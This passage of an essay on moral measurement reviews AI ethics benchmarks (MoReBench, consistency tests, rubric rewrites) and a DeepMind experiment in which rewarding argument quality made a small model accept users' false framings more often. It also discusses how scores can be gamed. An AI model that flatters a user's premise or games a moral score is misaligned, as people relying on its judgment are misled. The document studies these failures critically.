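| States a clear conclusion | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Recommends leaving Alex behind with Maya | −3 | No | 3 |
| Total | 11 (ignoring the minus sign) | | 9 |

A response earns points for meeting positive criteria and for avoiding negative ones. The score is the percentage of available points earned, which here is 9 ÷ 11, or 82%. If the model had also recommended leaving Alex behind, it would have scored 6 ÷ 11, or 55%. A blank response would score 3 ÷ 11, or 27%, because it avoids the harmful recommendation. On the whole benchmark, where negative criteria are rarer, a blank response would score about 10%.

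A model that told the team to push on could also score 82, because Chiu and colleagues wanted to score the reasoning and not the conclusion. They had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets averaged 53 and 55. Experts also wrote deliberately weaker arguments, some in the style of a middle-school pupil, and the scores of the weak, medium and strong arguments differed significantly. So the rubrics can detect large differences in quality without favouring one side.

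That is a real achievement, but like the wisdom scales, the rubrics can't show which advice was better. Many readers will think the climbing case isn't evenly balanced, and that a team with a confused climber at high altitude should go down. Ruth would also score much higher than Paul on a rubric for Dana's dilemma, because she talked for an hour and mentioned everything.

The AI judge seems about as reliable as a person. On a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect, the judge scored 77 against one expert, and a second expert scored 75 against the first. The two experts therefore often disagreed about whether a response met a criterion, even though each criterion was supposed to be objective.

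### What the MoReBench scores show

Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models on half of the dilemmas and kept the other half private. They scored each model's final answers and also its thinking traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers. The averages were as follows:

| What the criteria cover | Share of all criteria | Satisfied in thinking traces | Satisfied in final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
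| Identifying relevant considerations | 39% | 52.7% | 68.9% |
| Clear reasoning | 13% | 53.6% | 72.1% |
| Weighing considerations against one another | 24% | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Helpful outcome | 16% | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| Harmless outcome | 8% | 81.1% | 85.1% |

The models did best at avoiding harm and worst at explaining how the considerations fit together. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because both harmlessness criteria in the climbing rubric are things to avoid, and an empty response would meet them. The second result is more interesting because weighing considerations is closer to what people mean by judgment.

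The paper focuses on the thinking traces, which give a more pessimistic picture than the final answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 36.1 for its traces and 74.3 for its final answers. But Google and some other companies release only summaries of their models' traces, so a low score may mean that the summary left something out. This makes the final answers a fairer basis for comparing models.

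Some evidence suggests that models' reasoning traces affect their decisions. When Chiu and colleagues replaced the traces with an expert's argument for the opposite choice, the models changed their decision 81% to 92% of the time, compared with at most 10% when the expert argued for the same choice. It's a little alarming that a single opposing argument can reverse most decisions, since a person who changed their mind that often would not seem to have judged the matter for themselves.

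Length also affects the score, because longer responses have more chances to meet a criterion. The researchers therefore also report a "hard" score, which is the ordinary score per 1,000 characters of average response length. This changes the ranking. GPT-5's traces score higher than Claude Opus 4.1's on the ordinary measure (61.3 to 50.9) but lower on the hard one (15.7 to 40.0).

The correction is also easy to exploit. If a model's replies were all 50 characters long and earned only the 10 points that a blank page gets, its hard score would be 10 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 200, five times the best score of any real model. Dana might well prefer a short answer to a long one, but nobody has shown that points should be divided by length.

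The scores correlated only weakly with models' results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge, and small models often beat large ones from the same company. Chiu and colleagues conclude that ability in those subjects doesn't predict moral reasoning. If true, this would be important because the older ethics benchmarks mostly tracked general ability. But with 14 models, a correlation has to be above about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Chiu and colleagues also suggest that small models may do well because they write down more of their reasoning.

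The experts' strong arguments averaged about 54, while the models' final answers averaged 72. If both figures are on the same scale, either the models reason better than people with training in philosophy, or the rubrics reward something other than good reasoning. The experts wrote only about 500 words, but length can't fully explain the gap, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote even less on average and scored 63. A philosopher making a case will leave out points that don't affect the conclusion, and on this benchmark every omission lowers the score.

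MoReBench deals with pluralism only in part. Its experts were told not to rely on any moral theory, but 83% of them came from the United States, Britain or Canada. A companion set of 150 dilemmas tests whether models can reason within a particular theory when told to. Models' reasoning traces scored highest on Kant's ethics (65.9) and Bentham's utilitarianism (64.8), and lower on Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0). Each theory had its own dilemmas and rubrics, though, so the Aristotelian ones may have been harder.

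### When models write the rubric

Zhu and Lazar think the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. Lazar also co-wrote the study with the buried facts, so he doesn't routinely defend the models. They object mainly that the experts and the models had different tasks. The experts listed everything an answer might consider, while the models had to write one answer. So Zhu and Lazar had models write their own rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, and the same AI judge checked how much of the experts' rubrics the models' versions covered.

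| Model | Experts' rubric captured by the model's rubric | Score for the model's ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

The three leading models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the considerations the experts had listed, far more than in their ordinary answers. This is good evidence that the models can identify considerations that their ordinary answers leave out. Zhu and Lazar reasonably add that moral reasoning isn't a matter of listing as many considerations as possible.

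But the small models did almost as well. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, captured 81.2%, and two of the other small models beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the leading models were 15 points ahead of the small ones on ordinary answers but only 3 points ahead on rubrics. If the leading models are better reasoners, the new measure captures little of the difference.

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the moral knowledge. They may be right, because listing what matters in these dilemmas may be easy. The climbing dilemma states that turning back would jeopardize years of grant funding and damage people's reputations, and two of the experts' criteria are that a response considers the funding and that it considers the reputations. A model can satisfy both by repeating what the dilemma says. Kilov and colleagues took away this help in their second experiment.

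The judge may also be accepting vague matches. A list that includes "considers the effects on everyone involved" could seem to cover half the criteria in any rubric. Researchers could check this by comparing a model's rubric for the climbing dilemma with the experts' rubric for a different one. If the model's rubric still captured 60%, most of the 81.2% would reflect generic points that fit any dilemma.

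Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that appeared only in the models' rubrics or only in the experts'. Across 100 dilemmas, the rubrics from 11 models had 5,748 of these and the experts' had 2,542, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. However, about 80% of the models' surplus was in two categories, practical wisdom or framing (such as connecting the reasons to the conclusion) and humility about what one knows. The experts had slightly more considerations about consequences and harms, 917 to 878. Zhu and Lazar admit that general advice about how to reason may not count as a moral consideration. GPT-5.4 also helped decide which considerations were unique to each side, and its own rubrics had the best ratio.

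### Rewriting the experts' criteria

The reanalysis is strongest on the wording of the experts' criteria. Many of them break the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should fit most good answers. In the climbing rubric, for example, a response loses 3 points if it doesn't concede that Maya seems to want to push on, which a good answer might not repeat. Another criterion calls Alex the strongest climber, although the dilemma describes Alex only as the most reliable.

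GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the public dilemmas and proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. Together they changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose by 18.4 points, from 70.9 to 89.3. The 44% figure is debatable because an AI model decided which criteria broke the rule, and it was the strictest of the three that Zhu and Lazar tried. But the rewriting doesn't seem to have favoured the models that did it, since every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points.

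A more general criterion is nearly always easier to meet, so the higher scores are unsurprising. They show that the original scores depended heavily on wording, so a score of 70 was never good evidence of poor reasoning, but they don't show that a score of 89 is evidence of good reasoning. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. Gemma 3 4B, another very small model, scored 89.0, about the same as GPT-5.4 (89.9) and well above Claude Sonnet 4 (84.2).

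A test that nearly every model passes can still be useful as a minimum standard, like the clear cases in a test with set answers. To show that it measures the quality of reasoning above that minimum, its defenders would have to show that it gives higher scores to reasoning that people already have grounds to call better. The original rubrics passed a check like this on the experts' weak, medium and strong arguments, and the rewritten rubrics should have to pass it too. Zhu and Lazar also say that their method doesn't assess whether a conclusion follows from the reasons, or whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons.

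### Consistency without an answer key

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, avoid rubrics and experts altogether. They argue that whatever values an AI system is meant to follow, its decisions have to be consistent before it can follow any. They test this by putting models in charge of simulated jobs. In one, a model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a harmful spill. Either choice is defensible, so the model loses nothing for choosing one over the other. It has to meet four conditions instead:

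| Condition | What it requires | How a model could fail in the spill case |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stability | Rewording the case doesn't change the decision | It stops the leak under one wording and waits under another |
| Monotonicity | As the stakes rise, the decision changes in one direction only | It acts on a small leak, waits on a medium one and acts on a large one |
| Decisiveness | The same case gets the same decision each time | It acts in half the runs and waits in the other half |
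| Pareto viability | The model never picks an option when everyone concerned prefers another and the authorities allow it | It waits even though its manager has given permission to act and everyone wants it to |

The other two jobs involve selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and telling a bank's customer how the bank uses personal data. For each job, Libert and colleagues wrote five wordings of the case at five levels of seriousness, and also made versions in which one choice was clearly right. Each model made 3,500 decisions per job. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four results, which is lowered more by one bad result than an ordinary average is. A model that scored 0.9 on three and 0.1 on the fourth would average 0.7, but its geometric mean would be 0.52.

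None of the nine leading models they tested was consistent across the three jobs. At one level of seriousness, rewording alone changed how often a model chose an action by 99 percentage points. The model nearly always acted under one wording and almost never under another, so its choice depended on the wording. The cases were close, and a person might also hesitate over them, but hesitation wouldn't produce so large a change.

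This is the best evidence so far that models' good answers don't come from stable moral reasons, at least in hard cases. Libert and colleagues also say such systems aren't yet the kind of thing one can align with human values. That seems too strong, because a model could be unstable in dilemmas where both choices are defensible and still reliably refuse to help with a murder. The study also has no human comparison, and people's moral judgments shift with wording too, though probably by less than 99 points.

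A consistent agent can also have bad values. An agent that sold the most expensive plan to every confused pensioner, except when everyone concerned objected, could meet all four conditions. Libert and colleagues accept this and describe their conditions as a minimum standard. Their method also relies on some moral assumptions, because someone has to decide that two wordings are morally equivalent. Requiring decisiveness is debatable when two options are on a par, since flipping a coin may then be reasonable. Even so, a company that treats two identical customers in opposite ways owes them an explanation.

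A general score for a model would need many more than three jobs, because success in one job didn't predict success in another. It would also need fixed settings, because changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, moved some results by up to 48 percentage points. For now, the method is better suited to testing a particular system before a company uses it than to ranking models by their moral competence.

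### Wise machines

Some researchers want to test models for wisdom instead. In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024), Samuel Johnson, Igor Grossmann and colleagues describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis alone can't solve. Some are rules of thumb, and others are metacognitive, such as recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. The researchers argue that AI systems are especially weak at metacognition, and that improving it would make them safer and more reliable in unfamiliar situations.

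This is close to the common model of wisdom that Grossmann and other psychologists proposed for people, and it has the same problem. Language models can very easily sound humble. A model can add "I may be wrong" and "consider how your spouse feels" to every answer, and a rater with a checklist will credit both phrases. Even very small models already do well at this kind of response on MoReBench-style rubrics.

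A convincing test would have to show that a model is less confident where it is more often wrong. Researchers can test this for predictions. Suppose a model advises thousands of people in situations like Dana's and each time estimates the probability that the secret will come out within a year. If the secret comes out in about 70% of the cases where the model said 70%, its confidence in those cases is well calibrated. But the model also has to weigh the risk of discovery against the daughter's happiness, and no later event will show whether it weighed them correctly.

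## What happens when a moral measure becomes a target?

A student who takes the Defining Issues Test for a psychology course gains nothing from a high score. If a law school admitted people by their scores, applicants would soon find out which statements count, and tutors would teach them to choose those. Applicants might not need tutors, since Emler's students raised their scores just by answering as a radical would.

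In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Sun and Schwitzgebel quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, which most people now know as Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, describes a second harm. The more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, American cities judged their police by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed. These deals made the figures less accurate and the courts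 less just.

When a measure becomes a target, people can raise the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure, as Dana's spouse did by arranging for the coach to raise their daughter's score. People can also come to care about the score instead of the quality. The spouse may have first wanted a good education for the daughter and later wanted the most selective college, whether or not she would learn more there. Better security at the test centre might have stopped the coach, but it wouldn't have changed what the spouse wanted.

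### Honesty tests for job applicants

Written integrity tests became more popular with American employers after 1988, when Congress banned most private companies from giving applicants lie-detector tests. Overt tests ask about theft directly, for example whether a worker who takes small items should lose his job, or whether the applicant has ever stolen from an employer. Covert tests ask about things like following rules and seeking thrills, so applicants find it harder to guess what the employer wants to know.

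The obvious objection to integrity tests is that a thief will lie on them. In a 1996 experiment, George Alliger and colleagues found that students could deliberately raise their scores on an overt test, especially after coaching, but that a covert test was much harder to beat. Experiments like this show how much people can fake, which may be more than they usually do. For personality questionnaires that make people choose between statements instead of rating each one, Martínez and Salgado's *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (2021) found less faking among real applicants than in experiments. Real applicants do still exaggerate. *Testing personality in student selection* cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which people took a personality test twice, once with something at stake, and scored moderately higher that time.

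Defenders reply that faking does little damage. Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018), in *The “g” in Faking*, cite a meta-analytic finding that it doesn't affect how well applicants' self-reports predict outcomes such as job performance. But faking can change who gets hired even when it barely affects prediction. Suppose a test would measure honesty at work perfectly, except that a fifth of applicants exaggerate by one standard deviation, and that these people are on average as honest at work as everyone else. The correlation between scores and honesty at work falls only from 1 to 0.93, but if the employer hires the top tenth, about 55% of the people hired will be exaggerators. This might not matter much for a test of sociability, but for a test of honesty it means that most of the new employees lied to get the job.

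Integrity tests are imperfect predictors even when nobody fakes their answers. In a 2012 meta-analysis by Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues, test scores had a correlation of 0.15 with job performance. Their correlation with misconduct at work was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 when the evidence came from employers' records. Records miss a lot of theft, which would lower the correlation based on them. But someone who hides his thefts on the test will probably also hide them on the later questionnaire, which would raise the correlation based on self-reports. A chain of shops that hires thousands of people may lose slightly less stock by using such a test, but it shouldn't conclude from a score that any particular applicant is a thief.

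### Points for good citizens

China's national social credit system consists largely of regulatory records on companies and of blacklists. One blacklist stops people from buying plane tickets if they have ignored court orders to pay their debts. The system doesn't give every citizen a single score for good behaviour, though many popular accounts say it does. A few cities and counties did try giving residents points, and those schemes are the closest thing to a working moralometer that any government has built.

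The best-known of China's local social credit systems is in Rongcheng, a small coastal city. As *MIT Technology Review* described it in 2022, the city began in 2013 to give each resident 1,000 points, then add points for good deeds and deduct them for bad ones. Under rules from 2016 that the city has since overhauled, residents gained 40 points for winning a national sports or cultural competition and lost 50 for spreading harmful information online. One resident lost 950 points in three weeks for repeatedly posting letters about a medical dispute. The rewards were modest. A 2018 report in *Foreign Policy* mentioned bicycle rental without a deposit and a discount on winter heating.

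Such schemes never covered most of the country. When the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed more than 2,000 Chinese internet users in 2018, only about 7% said they belonged to a local government scheme. In 2019 China's national planning agency said cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them.

Rongcheng's scheme could produce both of Campbell's harms. A resident who volunteers at a care home to get the heating discount still helps somebody, but the hours he records are no longer good evidence of kindness. Anyone who wanted to protect their points also had a reason to keep quiet about a hospital that had treated them badly. There is little good evidence on how often residents did either. Most may have ignored their scores, since the stakes were so low.

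### When the score replaces the value

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls the second mechanism value capture. According to Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, it happens when three conditions hold:

1. Someone has values that are rich and subtle, or is still developing them.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer a simplified version of those values, usually a number.
3. That version, without any adjustment, comes to dominate how they reason and decide.

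Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* gives a moral example. For years, the organisation Charity Navigator rated American charities mainly by the share of donations that went to the people they served rather than to overhead. Suppose Ruth wants to help sick people and has $1,000 to give. One charity spends 5% on overhead and uses the other $950 to treat 95 people at $10 each. Another spends 25% on overhead, including a good logistics manager who has cut the cost of treatment to $5, so the remaining $750 treats 150 people. To help as many people as possible, Ruth should choose the second. But if she has come to think that giving well means choosing low overhead, she'll choose the first and feel good about it. She might still say that she cares about helping the sick. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the number now determines how she applies her value, even though she still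 describes that value in the same way.

Ruth can use a number as a rough guide without value capture if she regularly checks whether it serves her real aim. Nguyen admits to using the overhead figure for years because it looked sensible to someone who knew almost nothing about charities. The damage from relying on it is fairly well documented. IZA World of Labor's *Are overhead costs a good guide for charitable giving?* reports that too much attention to overhead can lead charities to spend too little on skilled staff and so help fewer people. The head of Charity Navigator eventually joined the heads of two other organisations that inform donors in signing *The Overhead Myth*, an open letter against judging charities by overhead.

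Social media is a less clear case. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). Users who got more likes and retweets for expressing outrage went on to express more of it. The effect was small, at 2% to 3% more outrage for twice as many likes and retweets, according to The Swaddle's *How Retweets and Likes on Social Media Reward Moral Outrage*. The study also doesn't show that these users had come to value likes over justice. They may have picked up a habit without noticing, or taken the likes as a sign that others shared their concern.

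Nguyen's main complaint is that people live better when they adjust their values to their own circumstances, and that a standard number prevents this. The argument is convincing for exercise, where one person loves long runs and another loves climbing. It is less convincing for morality, because we don't want a judge to adapt the rule against taking bribes to his personality. Nguyen accepts that shared, rigid targets are sometimes worth their drawbacks, for instance in vaccination campaigns. But practical wisdom depends on the particulars of each situation, and a number that must mean the same thing everywhere leaves most of them out. Value capture is therefore a serious danger for a wisdom score and a lesser danger for a count of bribes.

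### Rewarding a model for good arguments

AI developers can turn a measure into a target very directly, through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it produces more of whatever earns a reward. In October 2026, three researchers at Google DeepMind reported what happened when they rewarded a model for good moral arguments. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, hoped that a model that learned to argue well would also learn to judge well. Their method had four steps:

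1. A larger model collected moral conflicts from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program kept the 156 in which, as the larger model had encoded them, a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both.
2. A small model, Gemma 4 4B, wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned theory, such as Kant's ethics or utilitarianism. It did this for five theories.
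3. The same model compared every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, and chose the better argument. If the choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
4. Training made the model more likely to write answers like those that won.

The model was a reasonable judge of arguments to begin with. On pairs written by people, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time when it reached a decision, and 93.3% of the time when the raters strongly preferred one argument. So the reward wasn't a silly one. The researchers then tested the trained model on three benchmarks that had played no part in the training:

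| What the test recorded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places (ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever person in the conflict was narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

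The first row shows a large improvement, with the model's verdicts becoming more than twice as stable. A developer who tested only for consistency would have missed that the model was no better at forming an independent view of a quarrel, questioned users' assumptions less often, and understood fables slightly less well.

The style of the answers helps to explain this. During training, the model learned to deliver verdicts, writing "must" and "should" more often, "because" and "though" less often, and shorter sentences. A model with no firm verdict may pick whichever option comes first, so learning to commit makes it more consistent when their order changes. But it can commit just as firmly to a verdict that rests on a false assumption. If a user asks how to make his selfish sister apologise, the quickest way to answer confidently is to assume that she is selfish. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues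 suggest that this is what happened, since nothing in the training penalised a false premise. The training dilemmas also came with their facts settled, so the training probably did little to reward questioning them.

The new consistency also did not extend to arguments by people. When the trained model compared these again, its choice changed with the order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. The researchers also made the original model more consistent without training it, by putting four randomly chosen examples before each question. Only 4.3% of its verdicts then changed with the order, but it accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of cases.

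These results come from one small model, with each version trained only once. The rise in accepting the user's framing was measured by an AI judge. A larger judge also found a rise but gave different figures, 54.3% and 58.6%, so only the direction is trustworthy. The fall on fables doesn't depend on a judge, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 4.8 points. Two variants of the training, one with invented dilemmas and one that also shaped the model's private reasoning, produced the same split between consistency and judgment. A larger model, or one rewarded by a separate judge, might do better.

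The reward here was for argument quality, not consistency. That makes the result more worrying for tests like Libert and colleagues', which check whether a model's verdicts stay stable, because training for something else can make verdicts more stable without improving the model's judgment. Scores on a rubric like MoReBench's could also rise without better judgment if a developer used the rubric as a reward, since the model could learn to mention every consideration without weighing any of them.

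Training also makes it harder to distinguish faking a score from caring about it. A job applicant who fakes an integrity test can go back to her own views about stealing afterwards. The reward changed the model itself, which had no other moral views to go back to.

### What happens without a score

People who want moral measures can fairly reply that unmeasured goals tend to lose out to measured ones. Nguyen's own work supports them. When Nguyen's university colleagues drew up targets for defending the humanities, they settled on the number of posts and the diversity of the staff. Everyone may have cared about creativity too, but they left it out because they had no measure of it that others could track over the years. Similarly, if a company judges its chatbot by how many users come back the next day, honesty will probably suffer unless someone measures that too.

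This is a good argument for some moral measures, but not for attaching rewards to a single score. Defenders can say that researchers do less harm if they use several measures, change them from time to time, and use the results only for research or feedback. The ethics professors in Schwitzgebel and Rust's studies, for example, didn't know anyone was counting the cups they left behind, so the count gave them no reason to tidy up. It is also harder to fake several measures at once. In the DeepMind experiment, for example, the tests of framing and fables exposed what the consistency test alone would have missed.

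Each part of this advice has a weakness. Several measures can end up combined into one. Charity Navigator now uses about 50, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *With 200,000 Nonprofits Rated, the New Charity Navigator Aims High, Falls Short*, but it still combines them into a rating of up to four stars, and a busy donor will look at that rating. Changing the measures makes it harder to compare one year with another, which was the problem with the human rights reports. And removing the rewards doesn't always prevent value capture. Nguyen's example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its creators published it with strong warnings that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, and no money or power depended on it. Governments largely ignored the warnings and tried to improve their rank.

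Still, a government that tries to rise in such a ranking may build some schools, while a burglar who confesses to crimes he didn't commit helps nobody. Rewards make faking much more tempting. Without them, the remaining danger is mostly that people take the number too seriously. That risk seems worth taking for research and teaching, provided that somebody keeps checking the number against what it is meant to measure.

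### Rules for using moral scores

Sun and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that even a rough measure of moral goodness could help voters keep cruel people out of power, or show which kinds of moral education work. But they point out that people can reasonably disagree about morality, so a score will misjudge anyone whose reasonable views differ from those of its designers. Any realistic score will also be inaccurate, and people will learn to exploit its inaccuracies.

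Sun and Schwitzgebel give two answers to the objection that employers and voters already judge people's characters badly, so even a mediocre test might be an improvement. The first is that a score that looks scientific will make people overconfident, whereas a person who judges by instinct often knows that the judgment is shaky. The second is that if every employer uses the same test, they will all make the same mistake about you, whereas now a manager who misjudges you may be followed by one who doesn't. The second answer is stronger. If scores correlated with real goodness at only 0.30, and every employer turned away the lowest-scoring tenth of applicants, about 29% of the people they turned away would be better than average.

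They make five recommendations:

- Learn from a range of philosophical, religious and cultural traditions before deciding what to measure.
- State the moral assumptions behind the measure, so that others can criticise them.
- Make it possible to understand how the measure produces its scores.
- Measure something specific, such as acts of compassion, and claim no more than that.
- Consider what is at stake before acting on the scores.

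The third recommendation conflicts with the need to prevent faking, because people can prepare for a test they understand. Sun and Schwitzgebel admit this and advise against drawing conclusions about individuals, which leaves people with little reason to cheat. They allow a possible exception for high-stakes cases where a poor measure is better than none, such as judging political candidates, as long as the score is only one consideration among many. But people also have the most to gain from faking in those cases.

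Even a perfect measure would raise moral problems. An employer who rejected an applicant for bad character would be punishing them before they had done anything wrong in the job. Sun and Schwitzgebel also suggest that a person's character may be private, and that nobody should measure it without permission. If so, secret tests such as Hartshorne and May's puzzle boxes with a coin inside are the hardest to justify, even though they are the hardest to fake.
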